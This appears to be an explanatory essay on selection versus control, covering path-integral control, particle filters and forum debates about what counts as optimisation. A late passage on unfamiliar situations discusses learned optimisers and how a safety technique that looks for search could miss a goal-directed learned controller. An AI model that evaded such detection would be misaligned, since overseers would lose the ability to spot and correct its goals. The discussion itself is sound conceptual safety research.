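A controller needs $h$ or $z$ to steer, and it can estimate them by selecting among paths. Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* treats continuous processes in which noise and control push in the same directions. His controller simulates many unsteered paths from the current state and gives more weight to those with lower costs. The best control to apply now is the weighted average of the paths' initial random pushes.

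The counter shows why this works. Three of its four successful paths begin with +1 and one begins with −1, so their first steps average +0.5. The steered counter's first step is up three quarters of the time, so it also averages +0.5. A controller that used Kappen's method would discard hundreds of simulated runs before each step of the real run.

Averaging over successful paths can produce a control that steers away from the nearest target. In one of Kappen's examples, a jittering particle must pass through one of two narrow gaps in a wall, at +1 and −1. Suppose it is at 0.1, slightly nearer the upper gap, and the jitter has strength 1. Half a second before the wall, the best control pushes it toward the upper gap at 0.19 units per second. Two seconds before the wall, the best control pushes it gently back toward the middle, where there is no gap. With that much time left, jitter alone may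 well carry the particle to either gap, so it is too early to put effort into steering toward one of them.

Simulating unsteered paths is often hopeless in practice. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) compares it to switching on a machine and waiting for noise to produce interesting behaviour. In another two-gap problem, Kappen found that 100,000 unsteered simulations could leave an error of about 6 in the estimated cost, because most hit the wall. When he guided the simulations along the best noise-free routes and corrected for the guidance, 100 simulations per starting point kept the error to around 0.1.

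The correction divides a path's ordinary probability by its probability under the guidance. For the perfectly steered counter, this gives $\tfrac1{16} \div \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$ on every path, which is the exact chance of success, so a single run is enough to find it. An unsteered run shows only whether that run succeeded. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) proves in general that the best controller is also the best sampler, and that better samplers are better controllers. A program can therefore start with crude steering, use it to get more informative simulations, and use those to improve the steering. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing* (2025) applies such guided simulations to factory machinery.

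### Moving guesses instead of replacing them

Steering can also replace selection in programs that estimate a hidden state from noisy measurements. A standard particle filter keeps a population of guesses about the state, called particles, and simulates each one forward. When a measurement arrives, the filter draws a new population from the old one, tending to copy the particles that predicted the measurement well and drop the rest.

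Yang, Mehta and Meyn (2013), in *Feedback Particle Filter*, keep every particle and push it toward agreement with the measurement. Each push is a gain times an error, where

$$\text{error} = \text{measurement} - \tfrac12(\text{this particle's prediction} + \text{the population's average prediction}).$$

Their filter works in continuous time, but a single reading shows the difference. Suppose a filter's guesses about a room's temperature form a bell curve around 60°F with a standard deviation of one degree, and a thermometer with errors of the same size reads 62°F. By Bayes' rule, the guesses should now form a bell curve around 61°F with a standard deviation of 0.71 degrees.

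The standard filter makes a guess of 61°F 55 times as likely to be copied as a guess of 59°F. *Optimal Transportation Methods in Nonlinear Filtering* (Taghvaei and Mehta, 2021) gives a formula for bell curves that a steering filter can use to slide all the guesses upward and draw them closer together. It moves the guess of 59°F to 60.3°F and the guess of 61°F to 61.7°F. With enough guesses, both filters produce the same distribution, but the steering filter discards none of its guesses.

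Yang and colleagues prove that their filter's particles have exactly the right distribution at every moment, provided the initial distribution is right and the gain is exact. Finding the gain means solving a differential equation at each time step that depends on how the whole population of particles is spread. Mehta and Meyn (2019), in *Diffusion map-based algorithm for Gain function approximation in the Feedback Particle Filter*, describe approximating the gain as the main challenge.

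Yang and colleagues tested their filter on a linear system, where the gain is easy to calculate, and found it faster than a standard filter, which spent much of its time resampling. Their filter was slower when they used a general-purpose method to calculate the gain. When the hidden state was unstable, the standard filter's simulations diverged, while theirs kept tracking it. Taghvaei and Mehta add that the number of particles a standard filter needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden quantities, and that feedback can lessen this problem.

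### What each conversion needs

Selection needs a process that can restart from the same state, a way to recognise success, and a way to discard failures. A simulated counter meets all three requirements. Demski's missile flies only once, so nobody can discard a miss and try again. Selection also takes many runs when success is unlikely, because the expected number of runs is one divided by the chance of success. *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (2026) gives this as the reason physicists avoid brute force when they study rare events.

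Steering needs $h$ and actuators that can change the probability of each step as $h$ requires. Someone has to compute $h$ first, using a formula, working backward from the end, or simulating runs and discarding those that fail. If $h$ comes from simulation, a steered run with no failures may depend on many failed runs in that simulation.

Now suppose a coin that the controller cannot influence decides each of the counter's steps. The controller can still calculate that a first step up would raise the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/8, but it cannot make that step more likely. Whatever it does, the counter finishes at +2 in a quarter of runs. Selection works as before, because an observer can discard the other three quarters of the runs without influencing any of them.

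Todorov's method excludes such cases by requiring that control and noise can cause the same changes of state. He considers this more limiting than the requirement that the control cost be a KL divergence. Kappen's version also requires the control cost to be low in directions where the noise is strong and high where it is weak.

The outcome of a real action often depends on luck as well as choice, so selecting on the outcome mixes the two up. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster (2022) studies AI systems that learn from recorded runs to predict which action goes with a given return. The user then asks for a high return, and the system takes the action it predicts. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. In every recorded run that paid 10, the agent gambled. A system asked for 10 will therefore gamble every time, but it can't reproduce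 the luck in those runs, so it will lose 8 on average.

Paster's remedy is to sort recorded runs into groups whose average returns don't depend on luck, and to ask for a high average. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a randomising opponent, the system's returns came much closer to those requested. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and Schuurmans, 2022) addresses the same problem by separating what a policy controls from the randomness of its environment.

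The controller may also need to remember how it reached its current state. Suppose the counter must finish at zero and must visit −1 on the way. If it reached zero after two steps by going up and then down, it must go down next, but if it went down and then up, it can go either way. The controller therefore can't choose the next step from the position and time alone. For conditions on a quantity that accumulates over a whole run, Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, show that steering by the current state alone matches selection in the limit of very long runs. In shorter runs, the controller can generally restore the match by including the running total in its state.

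### Three processes with the same paths

A pack of cards can also produce the counter's four paths with equal probability. Someone shuffles three cards marked "up" and one marked "down", turns them over one at a time, and moves the counter accordingly. The chance that the next card is marked "up" is the number of "up" cards left divided by the total number of cards left, which is the same as the steering rule. But the shuffle has fixed the whole path in advance, so this is open-loop control.

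An observer who saw only the finished paths could not tell the cards, the steered counter and the selector apart. A fault would reveal the difference. Suppose the mechanism that moves the counter goes the wrong way one time in ten:

| Process | Share of its finished runs that end at +2 |
|---|---|
| Selector | 100% |
| Steered counter | 83% |
| Shuffled cards | 68% |

The selector is unaffected, since a fair coin is still fair if one toss in ten is reversed, and the selector discards every run that ends elsewhere. The steered counter can make up for some early slips because each step depends on its current position. The cards don't adjust for slips, so they succeed only if there are no slips or if two slips cancel out.

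Changing the target also separates them. If the target changes to zero after the second step, the steered counter is at either zero or +2, so it can still reach zero by changing the odds of its last two steps. The cards can't adjust without a new pack. A selector that has kept records of all its runs can be given the new target after they finish and pick out those that ended at zero, but a record of runs steered to +2 contains none of these.

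The conversion therefore preserves less than a reduction of behaviour, which requires two systems to act alike in every situation. Taghvaei and Mehta similarly point out that infinitely many ways of moving a filter's particles give the right distribution at every moment, so the distribution doesn't determine how any particle moves from one moment to the next.

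## Proposals for keeping, redrawing or dropping the distinction

The selector, the steered counter and the shuffled cards were easy to tell apart because we knew how each one worked. Many systems are harder to classify, and Demski admitted in *Selection vs Control* that he had no precise formal statement of the difference. He considered several boundaries and had doubts about each. Other writers have since moved the boundary, replaced it, or argued that it depends on who is describing the system.

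### Demski's candidate boundaries

The quality of feedback does not seem to separate selection from control. In principle, a selector can get an exact score for any candidate, while a controller learns the full result of its actions too late to change them. But a chess program can't play out every continuation, so it looks some moves ahead and estimates the rest, and Demski still considers its search a clear case of selection. He says the same of stochastic gradient descent, which measures the slope on a random sample of the data, though that example is weaker because plain gradient descent never compares two candidates. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would also still be a controller.

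Another possibility is that a controller's choices change its later options, unlike a selector's. A missile that turns left can no longer make some of the turns it could have made before, whereas a search that measures one route can still choose any of the others. In Demski's view, hill climbing is still selection, because the other candidates remain available even though it considers only small changes to its current one.

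Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. No pull affects the odds of the next, yet he calls this a control problem because the gambler wins or loses money on each pull. Suppose one machine pays £1 on 60% of pulls and another on 40%. Someone with 100 free test pulls who only wants to identify the better machine can split them evenly, and the better machine will come out ahead about 97% of the time. For a gambler who keeps the winnings, the same plan earns £10 less on average than playing only the better machine. Well before the hundredth pull, the gambler should switch to whichever machine looks better.

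This suggests a boundary between offline methods, where only the end result matters, and online methods, where the outcomes along the way matter too. Nobody minds if a neural network performs terribly for most of its training, but a website's owner would hesitate to train one on live customers, because performance can drop sharply before it improves. The boundary also fits the heating update, which was a search on a computer and a controller in a house. Demski thinks people who ignore this boundary judge methods by the wrong standard. Researchers developed reinforcement learning for agents that learn as they act, but they often use it offline to produce a finished agent. He was therefore less surprised when black-box optimisation beat it on some problems.

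Demski considered this the best definition he had found, but he thought it put natural selection on the wrong side of the distinction. He also felt that it missed something, and that the real difference was closer to that between a map and its territory.

Demski's last candidate is a difference in point of view. Calling something a selector describes how it works, since it must have options, try them and evaluate them, while calling something a controller mostly describes how well it does a job, whatever happens inside. But people can also look at a selector from outside, as researchers do when they ask how a trained network performs on new data and treat the whole training run as one attempt at a good result. They can also look inside a controller for parts that serve as beliefs, goals and plans. Demski suggests that selection and control are then types of analysis more than types of object,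 though most objects suit one better than the other.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how these boundaries classify a thermostat, a gambler, a chess program and natural selection. The chess program has two rows because the moves it considers differ so much from the moves it makes. In each of the middle columns, "yes" counts toward selection.

| Case | Exact scores? | Later options unaffected? | Bad trials harmless? | Compares options? | Demski's view |
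|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Control |
| Slot-machine gambler | No | Yes | No | Depends on the gambler | Control |
| Chess program choosing a move | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Chess program playing a game | No | No | No | Yes | Control |
| Natural selection | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Selection |

The offline boundary, which depends on whether bad trials are harmless, matches Demski's view in every row but the last. Some commenters thought the boundary, not Demski, was right about that row.

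One commenter checked natural selection against Demski's own description of a selector and found that it met one of the four conditions. It gets direct feedback on each organism. But it can only modify organisms that already exist, so it can't try any possible candidate. How well an organism does also depends on what evolved earlier, because other organisms make up much of its environment. (A harmless butterfly that resembles a poisonous one is safer when such mimics are rare.) And evolution has no final output for which all the earlier organisms were only trials. A second commenter thought even the feedback was far from perfect, and added that evolution can't go back and works on the world directly, without a map, but granted that many variants exist side by side and only some survive.

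Natural selection qualifies as selection if the term just means producing variants and keeping the better ones. The other conditions describe how a computer carries out selection. Evolution can still look like control to someone who has to deal with it, and another commenter gives the example of trying to wipe out a mutating virus. In the short term, evolution steers toward states in which the virus still exists, much as a thermostat compensates for an open door.

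### When candidates cost too much to evaluate

Demski claimed that a search becomes pure control as the resources needed to evaluate candidates go to infinity. A commenter who works on control systems called this backwards, arguing that people fall back on search when control theory gives them no answer, rather than falling back on control when search takes too many resources. Suppose a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 102°F. The owner could try many schedules for switching the heater on and off, but none will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. By contrast, a cook with an unfamiliar recipe may have to finish the dish to discover that there was too much salt in it from the start.

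The commenter's more technical example was the Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state by combining a forecast with a noisy measurement. Say the forecast of a room's temperature has an error variance of 4 and the thermometer has one of 1. If the filter gives the thermometer a weight of $w$, the combined estimate has an error variance of

$$4(1-w)^2 + w^2.$$

The formula $4/(4+1)$ gives the best weight, 0.8, without any trials. An engineer who instead tried weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would get error variances of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.85. Trying weights on a real room helps only if the engineer is unsure of the variances, and measuring those directly would also work. The commenter compared search to estimating an integral by adding up thin strips, and control theory to solving it exactly. But the commenter admitted to having just fixed an overshooting actuator by trying different settings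 for two minutes, when the mathematics would have taken much longer.

Demski answered that search works best in a game like chess, where the rules are fully known and nothing is random or hidden, so it doesn't depend on ignorance. Someone who knows little about a situation can neither design an optimal controller for it nor set up a useful search. He thought that people add a search to a controller when they have no direct rule, and add a controller to a search when blind trials become impractical.

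Demski and the commenter are mostly answering different questions. Demski keeps the task fixed and asks what is left when nobody can test a candidate, while the commenter asks which method an engineer should prefer. The commenter is right that a formula, where one exists, makes trials unnecessary. Some have proposed counting such direct solutions as a third category alongside selection and control. The Kalman weight would belong there, since the engineer calculates it without comparing weights or steering toward the best one.

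Demski's limit also offers less support than it might seem to for the claim that search is a kind of control. A program that must output a route without measuring any has a single attempt, like the missile. But it gets no readings on the way and has nothing to correct, so at most it resembles a furnace on a fixed schedule. According to another forum comment, an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control because it never considers a bad action. In both cases, the search has stopped comparing candidates by the time it reaches the limit, so any resemblance to control there doesn't make ordinary search a kind of control.

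### Searching a map or searching the world

Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, uses Demski's remark about maps to draw the boundary. In his terms, a route planner searches a map, meaning any model, while a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile and water running downhill all search the territory.

In his example, someone wants to pick from a pile the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight. With a balance, the person takes each rock in turn, throws it away if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise keeps it if it outweighs the best rock so far. With a scale and a spreadsheet, the person first records every rock's weight, then runs the same algorithm with the recorded weights as input instead of the rocks themselves, and finally has to find the chosen rock in the pile.

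A map takes work to make, but it can be used for many tasks, including ones its maker didn't foresee. If half the rocks in a pile of 1,000 are heavier than the reference, the balance procedure takes about 1,500 comparisons, and about 1,500 more for each new reference weight. A commenter pointed out that the person could instead sort the rocks first. That takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, but each reference then needs only about ten, so sorting takes fewer comparisons in total from the seventh task on. Wentworth formalised this advantage in his version of the good regulator theorem, where a regulator stores information before it learns its task.

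Searching the territory requires fewer assumptions. The spreadsheet procedure can fail if the scale drifts during weighing, the spreadsheet contains a typing error, or the person picks up the wrong rock at the end. The balance procedure depends only on the balance. For the same reason, many feedback controllers work well even if the engineer's model of the plant is slightly wrong.

Some commenters on Wentworth's post objected that a map is physical too. A spreadsheet is a pattern of charges in a computer, so they saw the only difference as where the system stores its information. Others thought the distinction was a matter of degree. A person looking for an ice cream stand in a park glances back and forth between a phone and the path ahead, and the brain combines both into one picture of where to go. These objections are correct, but a simple test still distinguishes weighing rocks on a balance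 from comparing their weights in a spreadsheet. If someone chips a large piece off a rock after the weighing, the balance will register the change, but the spreadsheet will still contain the old weight. If someone mistypes a weight, the spreadsheet's answer may change even though no rock has. A constantly updated map would blur this difference, as combining the phone's map with the view ahead does.

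A more serious problem is that this boundary cuts across the one it was supposed to explain:

| | In a model | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Compares candidates and keeps the better | The van-route program | Weighing rocks on a balance; natural selection |
| Moves by feedback without comparing | Gradient descent on a computer | A thermostat |

*Control vs Selection*, a later forum post that applies Demski's terms to civilisation, gives another example for the top right corner. Someone with a device that teleports them anywhere and back could find a target by visiting one place after another. This is selection even though it happens in the world, because the return trip undoes each trial. The post's author still associates selection with work in the optimiser's mind, and the two usually do go together, because trials are usually much easier to undo in a model.

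Wentworth's argument for the boundary gives him an answer to the claim that every controller ranks its actions. He says that counterfactuals always exist in a model. The forecast that the house would cool to 61°F is part of the designer's model of the house, and a controller can minimise an expected cost under some model without representing that model. So the ranking belongs to whoever has the model. He still calls the thermostat a search, but only in a sense that also covers water running downhill.

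### Optimising systems

Demski and Wentworth both look for a part of the world that does the optimising. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The starting range is called the basin of attraction.

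One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. With a step size of 0.05, it goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39. If someone then changes the current estimate to 0.5, the program continues through 0.68, 0.88, 1.10 and 1.27 and converges to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests, however. If the new value is −1, the program converges to −1.41, because the function is symmetrical. A team of builders with a blueprint behaves similarly, rebuilding a wall if someone knocks it down. Billiard balls don't recover in this way, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

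Flint measures such systems in three ways. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large. Duality is how cleanly it divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase scores high on duality, and also on retargetability, since changing a few numbers in its memory would make it put the vase somewhere else. A tree is robust, since it can grow back from a stump, but it scores low on the other two measures. No single part of it does the optimising, and giving it differently shaped leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

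Demski had imagined a measure of "control power" that would rate bottle caps low and thermostats high, and robustness comes close to being such a measure. One commenter argued that even a bottle cap is a sort of controller, because it pushes back as hard as the contents push on it until it breaks. But on Flint's account the cap clearly doesn't qualify, because nothing tends to bring back a water molecule that gets outside the bottle.

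This approach avoids Yudkowsky's question of how improbable the result was, but it still requires counting configurations. Suppose someone adds ten switches to a thermostat's case, each of which springs back to "off". The number of starting configurations rises 1,024-fold while the target set stays the same size, but the thermostat heats the house no better. *Defining optimization* raises two other difficulties for such definitions. One is that someone could declare any outcome the target after the fact, much as a reward for obedience fits any policy. Flint's disturbances deal with most such cases, as the billiard balls show. The other is that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as optimisation, although people usually keep the word for something surprising or impressive. Flint accepts the ball as a weak example.

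In a review of Demski's post, Adam Shimi dropped the category of control and used Flint's definition of an optimising system instead. He divided optimisation into internal optimisation, which is search, and external optimisation, which is being an optimising system. He proposed that internal optimisation is a subset of external optimisation, so anything with a search inside it is also an optimising system. A commenter objected that a search with a false model of the world may optimise nothing in the world. Shimi replied that the search still drives the computer's own memory toward a good answer, so the computer is an optimising system.

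That reply works for the square-root program but not for every search. The person with the balance compares rocks and keeps the best. But if someone swaps the best rock so far for a pebble when the pile is nearly finished, the person won't recover the lost rock, because they go through the pile only once. Some searches are therefore not optimising systems, and thermostats are optimising systems that don't search.

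Shimi's internal category bears directly on the claim that every controller is a hidden search, because it makes the answer depend on what happens inside the controller. Flint asks instead whether something is an optimising system. A thermostat with its house and a computer running gradient descent both qualify, so search and control have something in common, but qualifying doesn't depend on whether either one ranks anything. The rock-weigher doesn't qualify, so the definition doesn't cover all search.

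### The describer's stance

Shimi's boundary depends on there being a fact about whether a system searches internally. Several of Demski's commenters thought the difference lay instead in how someone chooses to look at the system. One suggested that people see search when they picture themselves analysing a fixed reality, and control when they picture themselves changing it. Others appealed to Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. By that standard, a thermostat has the very abstract goal of being in one state and not the other, and would pursue it just as well if connected to a bathtub's water level or a car's speed.

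The argument for this view is that a system's parts don't come labelled. If a network trained to recognise cats came to model the world and make plans, its parameters would not be marked "world model" and "planner", and the same parameters might fit both a description in terms of goals and one in terms of rote responses. On this view, the useful question is when a simple description starts to predict what the system will do. Another commenter noted that a robot built on one strategy can imitate one built on another, so knowing how a system works inside may rule out little about its behaviour.

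People describing a system choose which question to ask about it, and for a chess program two questions are useful. Someone who wants to know who will win should treat the program as a controller, and someone who wants to speed it up should look at its search. But the answer to a given question need not depend on who is describing the system. Changing a stored cost from 0.74 to 0.70 altered the small search's choice, while the stored rule contained no such cost to change, and both facts held whatever stance anyone took. The stance view therefore accounts well for reducing control to search at the level of behaviour, since any controller's behaviour can be described as minimising some cost, but it leaves open whether the controller's mechanism is a search.

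### Loops around loops

Ngo's *On Goal-Models* keeps both categories and discusses which one contains the other. A chief executive can be thought of as steering, constantly adjusting to keep a company on an upward course. A student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer toward it and must first select among plans. Similarly, a dancer steers through a performance but first had to choose the piece, the style and the career. In these examples, selection looks like the outer loop and control like the inner one.

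Ngo then suggests a further loop outside both. People use criteria to select among plans, and he thinks those criteria come from controlling their own identities. Someone who thinks "I'm a good person" keeps adjusting their life to keep that true, partly by choosing goals that fit it and partly by avoiding evidence against it. When a commenter asked where identities come from, he answered that they fit earlier identities and ultimately go back to what the brain's chemistry rewarded. There seems to be no reason for the series to stop at a control loop, since learning from reward could equally well be a form of selection among habits.

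Another commenter thought the student was still exercising control in Demski's sense, because the student has only one career. The commenter's example of real selection was a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for a coach, and keeps the one the coach likes best. That seems right about the career itself. The student may well select among imagined careers, but that selection happens in a model, in preparation for a choice that can't be undone.

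Ngo also gives a reason to doubt that steering requires a ranking. A utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, suits simple quantities such as how much people consume. But an architect with a vision of a cathedral may not know how to score a cathedral that falls short of it, or what chance of one flawed cathedral would be as good as the certainty of another. The architect can still tell which change would bring the building closer to the vision. This is an intuition about what goals are like, and Ngo calls the idea inchoate, but it is consistent with the finding that a control law does not determine how the actions not taken would rank.

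### Unfamiliar situations

For people who worry about AI systems, the distinction matters mainly if it helps predict what a system will do in new situations. A commenter on Demski's post who had helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization* tentatively expected selectors to cope better than controllers in such situations. The commenter added that a definition based purely on behaviour would be better, because behaviour causes the damage, but those who wrote the paper had not been able to find one.

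In the discussion that followed, Demski described a learned controller that would be an awkward case. Like his missile, it would have an explicit model of the world and an explicit goal, but it would calculate its actions by formula. It might behave coherently in new situations, and a safety technique that looked for the heavy computation of a search would miss it. The paper's author doubted that formulae could go that far, and thought a rocket that had to pick its own target and evade countermeasures would probably need to search. But he also mentioned AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played complex video games well with no search built in, and said nobody knew whether they searched internally.

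Another forum comment holds nearly the opposite view, that for a given level of ability, search is more brittle and more likely to go catastrophically wrong. The van example shows how both views could be true. Suppose someone enters a 100-kilometre road in the program's map as 1 kilometre. A program looking for the shortest route will very likely use that road because it searches well, while a driver who follows the signs is unaffected by the error. The program is coherent in the sense that its output scores well on its own objective, but the van still arrives hours late. Demski noted that a search can only do as well as its model allows, while the agent's success depends on what actually happens. How a system copes with an unfamiliar situation therefore depends on whether its model still holds there, as well as on whether it searches.

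Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, also connects inner workings with behaviour in new situations, but draws the line between selective and predictive processes. A hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the ones that weren't resistant died. Training a network on Atari games by gradient descent is selective, and a program that searches ahead in Connect Four is predictive. Many processes, such as dog breeding, are mixtures of the two. Douglas argues that a predictive optimiser keeps achieving its goal in new conditions, within the limits of its world model, and that the products of selection tend to generalise badly. Human drives, for example, evolved because they led to offspring, but people use contraceptives.

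Someone who mistakes a selected thing for a predictive one may therefore expect too much of it or see intentions where there are none. Douglas thinks political extremists make this mistake when they notice that a system works against them and conclude that somebody designed it to. The opposite mistake is to assume that a custom is useless because nobody can explain it, even though generations of trial and error may have shaped it.

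Commenters on *Optimisation* found the categories hard to keep apart. One asked whether gradient descent is selective at all, since it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that each step can be seen as the best of all the small steps available. But gradient descent calculates that step without considering the others, so this reply has the same weakness as the claim that every controller ranks its actions. A third commenter asked whether prediction is just selection among hypotheses.

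Douglas's terms also don't match Demski's. The Connect Four program selects among moves in Demski's sense and is predictive in Douglas's. Douglas also counts a thing as predictive if its designer made predictions, even if it makes none itself. An ordinary thermostat would then be predictive, because an engineer worked out in advance what it would do. An identical thermostat would be a product of selection if the engineer had instead built forty random designs and kept the one that held the temperature best. Douglas's contrast is about how a system came to be good at something, so it doesn't bear on whether the thermostat compares its actions or whether the engineer's trials were a form of steering.
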